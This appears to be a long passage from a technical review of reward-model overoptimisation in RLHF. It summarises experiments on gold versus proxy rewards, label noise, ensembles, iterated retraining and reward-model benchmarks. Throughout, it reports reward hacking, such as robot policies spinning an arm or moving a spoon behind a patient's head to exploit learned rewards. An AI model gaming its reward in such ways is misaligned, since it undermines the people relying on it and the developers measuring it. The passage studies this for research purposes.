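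Hong and colleagues also tested other loss functions. One divides each margin by the combined size of the two scores. Enlarging all the scores by the same factor therefore doesn't change the loss, which cannot fall below 0.218 nats. With both prompts and response models new, this version's accuracy was 2.9 to 5.3 points below that of the ordinary loss, which suggests that low loss and inflated scores are not the whole problem. A hinge loss, which reaches exactly zero once every margin is wide enough, ranged from 0.9 points worse than the ordinary loss to 0.3 points better. A third version, which pushed preferred scores above zero and rejected scores below it, was 0.6 to 1.8 points worse. That result fits the theory that extra pressure to separate the scores is harmful, but changing the loss function may have had other effects.

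Hong and colleagues found problems with responses from new models, but none of their four smaller reward models is known to have come close to zero loss. The published training curves cover a single pass through the data, and the models trained with the ordinary loss misordered 15% to 19% of the familiar test pairs, so their loss on those pairs was at least 0.10 nats.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by saving copies of an ordinary and a regularised reward model during training, then comparing copies matched by training loss on the four test sets. If accuracy on new response models fell at the same loss for both, low loss would be the more likely cause. If it fell only for the ordinary model, the more likely cause would be the growth of its hidden states. The training labels would also have to include known errors, which Hong and colleagues' labels do not.

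## Experiments on optimising against a fitted reward model

Hong and colleagues' reward models were less accurate on responses from unfamiliar language models. Optimising a policy can move its responses even further from the training data. In experiments since 2020, such optimisation has led to reward hacking even when researchers trained the reward model for only one pass over the data. Reward hacking happens more easily when the labels are noisy, but few of these experiments vary how closely the reward model fits its labels.

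### Summaries and simulated robots

Stiennon and colleagues optimised several policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty. They asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with those written by the original Reddit posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with their choices. One of the heavily optimised policies had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from its starting point.

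The researchers trained their reward models for one pass, so repeated training on the same labels is an unlikely explanation. A second result also suggests that overfitting wasn't the cause. The researchers used best-of-N to optimise ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE has no training labels to overfit, yet quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

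At the optimisation strength the team normally used, the reward model predicted labelers' preferences fairly well, agreeing with them on 62% of comparisons between summaries from the optimised policies. People also found these comparisons hard, and the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the most difficult ones.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a much wider gap between accuracy and behaviour in simulated robots. They knew the true reward for each task and used it to label 52,326 pairs of recorded robot movements without errors. They trained a small neural network on these labels, then trained one policy on the network's scores and another on the true reward:

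| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Training accuracy was within about three percentage points of test accuracy on every task, and the researchers stopped training once validation loss had not improved for ten passes. The reward models had therefore not overfitted in the usual sense. Reinforcement learning had not simply failed to find good behaviour either, because the learned reward was higher for the bad policies than for the good ones. In the reaching task, the average learned reward was 45.0 for the bad policy and 3.4 for the good one.

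The bad policy in that task folded the robot's arm and spun it. Fast movement correlated slightly with reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The policy spun the arm so much faster than in the recordings that the speed term outweighed everything else. In the feeding task, most recordings showed the spoon approaching the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction and kept rewarding it after the spoon had passed the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

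These are practical examples of the mismatch between error and regret that Fluri and colleagues' theorems allow. The networks take at most a few dozen numbers as input, not text, so the size of the mismatch may differ in language models.

### A gold reward in place of people

Human labels are too expensive for measuring reward hacking in detail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the gold reward. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs, and kept another 10,000 for validation. They then optimised policies against each proxy and measured both the proxy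 and gold rewards throughout.

They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, and the gain in gold reward follows

gold reward = d(a − bd).

The coefficient a measures how quickly gold reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.1, to take illustrative values, the peak is 2.5 at d = 5, and the gain is gone by d = 10. Reaching that peak takes 25 nats, which for best-of-N means about 200 billion responses, so nobody would see the decline. Doubling b to 0.2 halves the peak to 1.25 and moves it to d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 responses.

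Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better:

gold reward = d(a − b log d).

The logarithm makes the decline more gradual. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike.

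Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and had a smaller b. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence and only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the optimisation early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

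The labels in this design contain no random errors, yet gold reward still fell. One possible cause is that the proxies' scores equal the gold reward plus independent noise, which selection then favours. Gao and colleagues show that if the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed, the share of a proxy gain that is real is

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise).

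If a reward model's errors are independent normal noise with the same variance as the gold reward, half of every gain in its score is a gain in gold reward, so gold reward never falls, however far optimisation goes. The researchers attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to errors that appear when responses leave the range of the training data, such as a preference for length that was harmless among responses of ordinary length. If memorised label errors affect new scores like independent normal noise, they would reduce a policy's gains without making it worse than it started. To cause a decline, they would have to produce larger errors on unfamiliar responses.

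By construction, the design leaves out hacking that comes from biases in human labels.

### How noise changes the picture

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-reward experiment with openly available models and added wrong labels. Their gold reward was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, and their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each proxy for five passes over comparisons from 46,000 prompts, with either none or 25% of the labels reversed.

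The reproduction of Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curves used the noisy labels because overoptimisation was hard to observe without them. It was limited to 12,500 responses per prompt, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Under the best-of-N law, noise seems to make the true reward peak within that range.

They also tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on identical labels, but with different random starting weights for the scoring layer and a different order of pairs. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways:

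- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average score minus a multiple of the variance between the five scores.

With noisy labels, best-of-N still overoptimised the mean score, because one proxy with a large error can raise the average. It did not overoptimise either of the cautious scores. All three scores gave a higher final gold reward than a single proxy, by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. However, with noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' chosen responses beat a single proxy's on only about 58% of prompts.

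In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited the gold reward. Policies trained without enough caution failed in obvious ways. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one repeated over and over that the airport was a major hub.

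The five proxies disagreed much more about responses when their training labels were noisy. The variance between them rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimised their mean score, but by only about 20% when it optimised the uncertainty-weighted score. The policy had evidently been exploiting errors that the proxies did not share, even though they had all trained for five passes over the same wrong labels. This is encouraging for ensembles, though the proxies may not have been close to zero loss.

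*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation of RLHF in which language models stand in for human labellers, tested what simulated labels need to reproduce overoptimisation. With human labels, policies that scored higher on the reward model won more comparisons up to a point and fewer beyond it. This decline did not appear with plain GPT-4 labels, but it did when the labels came from 13 different simulated annotators and some were flipped at random. The effect was strongest with both kinds of variation, but it also seemed to occur with random flips alone.

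The label flips were unbiased, and the simulated annotators used for training and evaluation had the same underlying preferences, so a difference in preferences cannot explain the decline in the simulation. Noise must have made the reward model easier to exploit. But Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall with perfectly consistent labels, so the decline can occur without noise. Noise may only reduce the amount of optimisation needed to reveal a reward model's errors.

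Label noise can lead to much worse policies without lowering the reward model's held-out accuracy. In Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, one kind of simulated labeller chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which made less than 3% of the labels wrong. Reward models trained on these labels had test accuracy at least as high as those trained on perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse.

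For the feeding task, the researchers compared each learned reward directly with the true one, using a distance that is zero when two rewards would favour the same policies:

| Labels used for training | Distance on training data | Distance on states the policy reached |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Slightly noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

With noisy labels, the learned reward was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the states the policy reached. In another comparison, a larger network had the same effect, reducing the distance between the two rewards from 0.233 to 0.210 on the training data but increasing it from 0.598 to 0.707 on the policy's states. A better match on the training data can therefore coincide with a worse one on the states the policy reaches, though each comparison covers only one pair of settings.

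### How much reward the comparisons can support

If a proxy's errors limit how far a policy can usefully be optimised against it, training the proxy on more comparisons should allow more optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that it did, but they found no simple formula for the relationship. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a validation loss close to chance, and optimising against them gained little gold reward. Above that threshold, more data brought higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation.

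Aouad and colleagues derive a formula from a deliberately simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and each suits a given prompt with probability p. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that no policy can improve on the starting policy's average gold reward by more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

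K limits the gain by restricting how far the policy can move. With K nats, a policy can do little better than picking the best of about e^K responses, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The gain is also limited by M, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Picking a response outside the comparisons gains nothing on average, since the labels contain no information about it.

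If σ is 1 and every response suits every prompt, the limit from the data is 3.77 for 600 comparisons and 5.16 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow roughly as log(pM), so each additional nat needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

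This upper bound holds however the developer uses the labels, so training to near-zero loss cannot raise it. But such training can affect how much of the possible gain a policy achieves. To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues score each response by its expected gold reward given all the labels. With these scores as the proxy reward, a policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, so optimisation cannot lead to reward hacking on average.

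Training to near-zero preference loss pushes scores away from the responses' expected rewards. If two responses appear in only one comparison and the label is certain to be right, the winner's expected reward is 0.56σ above average and the loser's is 0.56σ below. The ideal gap is therefore 1.13σ, or less if the label might be wrong. If σ is 1, a loss of 0.01 requires a margin of 4.6, about four times the ideal gap. Such wide margins favour responses with one lucky win, as in Zhu and colleagues' three-response example.

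To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they varied N in best-of-N and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also drew a second set of labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of these differed from the first set. Most of the differences were probably in pairs with similar gold rewards.

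They then fitted a straight line to peak gold reward against four functions of M. The table gives the share of variation that each line explains (R²):

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

Gold reward clearly grew much more slowly than M or its square root, with or without noise. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because the two functions rise almost in proportion between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The difference between their fits was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, but not for the smallest proxy. The fitted lines also have a free slope and intercept, so they test the shape of the growth but not the size of the bound.

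The experiment tests the limit from M more than the limit from K, because the researchers chose the best N for each proxy. Its main confounder is the amount of training. Training lasted one pass, with 600 comparisons per update, so the smallest data set allowed one update and the largest 500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more updates rather than more information. Larger data sets also covered more prompts, because each included prompt contributed all 300 of its comparisons.

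### Retraining on fresh comparisons

All of these experiments keep the reward model fixed. Developers can instead retrain it on new comparisons of the optimised policy's responses, then optimise again.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict what this would achieve. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward increases by

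b × d × log k.

With a = 1 and b = 0.3, a single round reaches its highest gold reward, about 3.1, when d is 10.3. Covering the same distance in four rounds would give 7.4. The researchers had not tested this prediction, and they expected it to fail for many very short rounds.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round, they added gold-reward labels for responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy from the same starting point for five passes, then optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

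Retraining helped a great deal. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original model exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergence. This held even when the researchers trained each proxy only on the latest comparisons, so a larger data set cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike the first round's comparisons, the newest ones covered the kinds of responses that optimisation produces.

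Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked even better, especially between 50 and 200 nats. It outperformed both sampling from the old and new comparisons while keeping the data set the same size and averaging the scores or weights of the successive proxies. Averaging scores worked better with the larger proxies.

The gains became smaller after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. Fresh comparisons seem to let a policy safely optimise a proxy further, but not without limit.

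Wolf and colleagues had the most reliable results when they restarted every round from the original policy. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the next two. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes several short rounds, each continuing from the last, whereas these rounds were long enough to overoptimise. Stopping each round earlier might have made it safer to continue from the previous policy.

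### Which experiments vary the fit

These studies differ in how long researchers trained the reward models, but most keep it constant within a study:

| Study | Passes over the comparisons | Labels made wrong | What the researchers mainly varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1 | None added | Strength of optimisation |
| Tien and colleagues | Until validation loss stopped improving | 0% to 10% | Noise, inputs, data and network size |
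| Gao and colleagues | 1 or 4 in one test, otherwise not stated | None | Data, network size and optimisation |
| Coste and colleagues | 5 | 0%, 25% or 35% | Noise and ensembles |
| Wolf and colleagues | 5 | None added | Fresh comparisons |
| Aouad and colleagues | 1 | 0% or 33.6% | Number of comparisons |

Only Gao and colleagues varied the number of passes directly, in a test reported in a footnote. They wanted to know whether proxies trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons did badly because they had too few updates. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one did not change the gold reward, but a single pass over 8,000 raised it substantially.

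This is only weak evidence that extra passes neither help nor harm, because the proxies had barely learned anything. Validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over the small data set and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip and 0.655 for the larger data set. A proxy that had fitted its labels with wide margins, but ordered new pairs hardly better than chance, would normally have a validation loss well above 0.693. The four-pass proxies had therefore probably not fitted their labels closely, unless the reported losses include the rescaling that the researchers applied to the scores after training. The test also had no label noise, and extra passes would be most likely to do harm when labels are noisy.

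Gao and colleagues do not state when they stopped training their other proxies. They found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. If this held generally, developers could use validation loss to choose when to stop training.

Coste and colleagues found an exception among five proxies trained for five passes on the same noise-free labels. The one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimised, while others with lower losses were. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the losses differed only slightly. Validation loss may distinguish a good proxy from one that has learned little, without predicting which of several similar proxies has an exploitable error. The robot experiments are stronger evidence against relying on validation performance, because some reward models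 with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Aouad and colleagues may come closest to optimising against one reward model at several stages of training. They kept the starting weights and the order of the comparisons fixed as M increased, and they describe some of the proxies as checkpoints. Within a single pass, however, a later checkpoint has learned from more comparisons instead of fitting the same ones more closely. With best-of-N, continuing the run into later passes would take fairly little extra compute, because each new checkpoint could score the same stored responses.

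The closest fit to the training labels was in an additional robot task from Tien and colleagues, in which a simulated animal learns to run. With 780 comparisons, the reward model reached 100% training accuracy and 97.1% validation accuracy. It still scored the policy optimised against it above an expert policy, even though the optimised policy succeeded 39.7% of the time and the expert 86.0%.

With 52,326 comparisons, training accuracy was almost the same, at 99.9%, but the reward model now correctly scored the expert policy higher. The policy trained on it did no better, with a success rate of 33.0%. The researchers attribute this to a failure of reinforcement learning, not a wrong reward. So two reward models that fitted their labels almost perfectly disagreed about which policy was better, and the one trained on more data was right. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely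 on forward speed, which the network received as an input, so a model that fitted the labels closely was unusually likely to have learned the correct reward.

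## Comparing many reward models: benchmarks and downstream results

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on held-out preference pairs. This accuracy predicts fairly well which reward models will pick good responses in best-of-N sampling, but much less well which will train the best policy. It also doesn't measure overconfidence, which near-zero training loss tends to produce.

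### What held-out accuracy can measure

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, so inflating every score leaves it unchanged. Accuracy is therefore a good check on whether further training has improved the model's ranking, provided the test labels are mostly right.

Wrong test labels make a good reward model look much worse than it is. If a random 25% of the labels are wrong, a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly scores only 70%. On the same test, a perfect model would score 75% and random guessing would score 50%.

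This narrow range makes reward models hard to tell apart. Suppose two of them disagree on 100 of every 1,000 test pairs, and the better one is right on 60 of those and the other on 40. The better model then leads by 2 percentage points in accuracy. With correct labels, a test of about 1,000 pairs makes that lead twice its standard error. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the lead shrinks to 1 point while the standard error stays about the same, so the developer needs about 4,000 pairs to reach the same ratio.

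A developer who knows the error rate ε can recover the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

A measured accuracy of 70% implies a true accuracy of 90% if the error rate of the human labels, ε, is 25%, but only 83% if ε is 20%. Since this rate is uncertain, accuracy on human labels is more useful for ranking reward models than for judging how good any one of them is.

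### How RewardBench 2 works

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues avoided much of this noise by choosing prompts with responses that they could check. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas. The last column gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring model in their paper:

| Area | Prompts | What makes a response correct | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
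| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judge it accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the majority answer of several models, with a check by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It handles a risky request as written guidelines require | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly different one | 98.4 |
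| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally good answers | 81.2 |

About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. In every area except Ties, the reward model scores four responses and earns credit only if it gives the one correct response the highest score. Random guessing would earn 25%. A model that ranks the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time would score between 70% and 90%, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same prompts.

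The Ties prompts test whether equally good answers get similar scores. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. The gap between the lowest correct score and the highest wrong score should also be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct scores. If "red" scores 6, "green" scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0, the model passes the first part but fails the second.

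Of all the parts of the benchmark, Ties depends most on the size of the margins. A label that favours one of two equally good responses is arbitrary, but a reward model can reach near-zero loss only by giving that pair a wide margin too. When Malik and colleagues trained for one to three passes on the Tulu data, extra passes raised the Ties score at the two lower learning rates but lowered it at the highest.

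### The leading scores

Models that led the original RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the new version. The Skywork model has the highest average in Malik and colleagues' paper, at 84.1, followed by two language models that act as judges, at 82.1 and 80.5. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) develops the judge approach further with a system that has no preference loss to minimise, in which a language model follows a written procedure, consults rubrics and runs checks before giving a verdict.

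*PoEM* (September 2026) still used the Skywork model as its example of a large reward model. Five smaller models from the same family, trained on the same preference data, scored between 61 and 76. Size evidently affects these scores, but they do not show how closely each model fitted its labels.

Rankings also change with the test. On *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which uses long answers, Skywork's 3-billion-parameter model outscored its 8-billion-parameter model by 74.9 to 71.5, although the smaller model is more than nine points behind on RewardBench 2. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests cases where the right answer depends on the person asking. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area. On questions about lifestyle and personal development, Skywork's 1-billion-parameter model scored 70.8% and its 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.0%.

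### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's score on their benchmark predicts its usefulness for selecting good responses. They used an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. For each of 113 reward models, they selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the average quality of the selected responses was 0.87.

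That figure may not hold for stronger language models. The team also tried generating responses with some of these, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among models of similar quality.

The results with reinforcement learning were very different. The team trained the same Tulu model with PPO against each of 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. Before PPO, its average was 54.1.

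| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, decent | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Based on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

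The benchmark identified the reward models bad enough to harm the policy, but did not help choose among the decent ones. Their benchmark scores were up to 19 points apart, while their PPO results differed by only 1.2 points. The best PPO result came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine.

The three reward models based on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, yet they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Tulu and Llama Instruct started from the same base model but were then trained differently, so a fairly small difference in lineage apparently mattered. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from their policy's own lineage, instead of using the finished reward model.

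These results do not establish why lineage matters. Poor judgement of the policy's original responses cannot fully explain it, because the Llama-based reward models were also the best at choosing among 16 of those responses. The problem must arise as the policy trains, either because its responses change or because it learns too slowly from the scores.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Earlier work had found the same weakness in accuracy as a metric, using reward models that differed only in label noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy as a fraction of the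 gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

Proxies with higher accuracy generally achieved a larger share of the possible gain. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies of similar accuracy could still lead to very different policies.

Accuracy would be enough if a proxy's scores were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The share of each proxy gain that is real would then be

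sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2)),

with the angle in radians. An accuracy of 75% would make half of every gain real, and 90% would make about nine tenths of it real. When Wen and colleagues compared their results with this relationship, some proxies fell far from it. Against one gold standard, the gold reward hardly declined as optimisation went on. Against another, it declined for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracies. The proxies' errors were therefore not just random noise.

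The most informative test pairs also depended on the method. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of PPO when the test compared very good responses with middling ones, and of best-of-N when it compared middling responses with poor ones. This makes sense if PPO pushes the policy further towards the best responses, where ordinary test pairs are rare. The study provides less evidence about near-zero loss, because its reward models were trained with a penalty on large scores.

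Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models on one data set, which had 3,853 training examples of long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. These reward models had trained for 2 to 5,730 steps, and their accuracies ranged from 44% to 77%.

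The design cannot support such a general claim. The researchers judged the policies with three other reward models, which were only 70% to 78% accurate. For each quality, the judge was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best reward model used in training. A policy that scores higher with such a judge may be better, or it may be benefiting from the judge's mistakes. The researchers also looked for the best results among many combinations of reward model and training length, which makes it more likely that the best results were lucky.

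They attribute the paradox to overfitting but do not report how well the reward models fitted their training data. The most accurate reward models did best on test data, so they had not overfitted in the usual sense. Another possible explanation is how much the rewards varied. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate one, though for factuality its scores varied less.

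### When scores barely differ

In theory, variation in the scores should matter. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. If the responses a policy is likely to generate all have nearly the same score, they provide little training signal, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

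(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

A thousandfold drop in reward variance makes the minimum time needed to raise the reward ten times as long. This bound applies to both the proxy reward and the gold reward. For a simplified policy that stores a separate value for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably raise the gold reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly if that model scores one good response far above all the others.

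They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. Five reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. A sixth used ArmoRM's scores but squeezed them together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
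|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one proxy outperformed ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues note that the negative correlation is partly due to their choice of reward models, which included an artificial one with perfect accuracy and low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the increase, at 0.94.

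High variance did not make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with four publicly available reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward but not in gold reward. Longer training on proxies could also lead to reward hacking. These findings do not apply to best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

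The theorem matters for reward models trained to near-zero loss because wide margins on training pairs do not guarantee varied scores on new responses. Suppose an early copy of a reward model has margins of 1 on its training pairs and a later, closely fitted copy has margins of 5, but both give the policy's new responses scores that typically differ by 0.5. If the developer divides each copy's scores by their standard deviation on the training responses, the reward variance on the new responses is 0.5 for the early copy and 0.02 for the later one. Razin and colleagues' minimum time is then almost three times as long for the later copy.

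Memorisation could produce this pattern, because a detail that identifies one training pair rarely appears in a new response. But close fitting could also spread the scores of new responses further apart, correctly or incorrectly. If close fitting enlarged all scores by the same factor, the rescaling would cancel the effect. Razin and colleagues did not measure reward variance at different levels of training loss, so their results do not show which outcome is most common.

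*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of a ranking mistake also depends on the policy. In one simulation, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. If the policy is much more likely to write the mediocre response at first, it learns to favour that response and then stalls. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 makes the policy find the best one sooner.

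They also prove that mistakes about sufficiently rare responses barely affect the policy within a given training time. The earlier example, in which a rare bad response came to dominate the policy, described the end point of optimisation, so the two results are consistent. The longer the training, the rarer a response has to be for the proof to apply.

These results led Shang and colleagues to propose a version of accuracy that doesn't count a mistake if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They trained four policies against 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the increase in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that increase was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

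### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if the probabilities implied by its margins match observed frequencies. Bai and colleagues found good calibration after one pass. Developers test calibration by grouping held-out pairs by predicted probability and comparing each group's average prediction with the observed frequency. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each group.

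If a reward model's margin is 4.6 on every held-out pair, this corresponds to a probability of 99% that the higher-scored response is preferred. If the model agrees with only 75% of the labels, its calibration error is 24 percentage points. Dividing every score by about 4.2 removes this error but leaves accuracy at 75%, so accuracy doesn't reveal the overconfidence.

A reward model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for ranking responses, for example if it gives both responses in every pair the same score and so assigns each a 50% chance of being preferred. Measured calibration also depends on how accurate the labels are. If a random quarter of them are wrong, a model that always picks the better response has to assign it a probability of 75% to be calibrated to the labels, but 100% to be calibrated to the true preferences. Small test sets also exaggerate calibration error.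 With 100 pairs in a group, even a perfectly calibrated model typically shows a gap of about 3 percentage points.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, calibration error barely predicted how well a policy would do. Its rank correlation with the outcome was 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy on the same test. The best-of-N result is unsurprising, because inflated scores do not change which response scores highest. The PPO runs had no KL penalty for inflated scores to outweigh. Calibration may matter more with a KL penalty, which developers usually use.

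### What each measure adds

A developer who wants to know whether close fitting has harmed a reward model needs several measures, because each misses something that another can detect:

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Better or worse ranking of familiar kinds of pairs | Overconfidence, rare faults and biases shared by the test labels | Labelled pairs, and more of them if the labels are noisy |
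| Held-out loss | Overconfidence and large mistakes | Whether the ranking got worse or the scores only grew | Nothing beyond the accuracy test |
| Calibration error | Probabilities that are too high or too low | Poor ranking by a model that is suitably unsure | No extra labels, but enough pairs to fill each group |
| Accuracy on new prompts and new response models | Reliance on familiar topics or styles | Faults that only optimisation brings out | New responses and labels |
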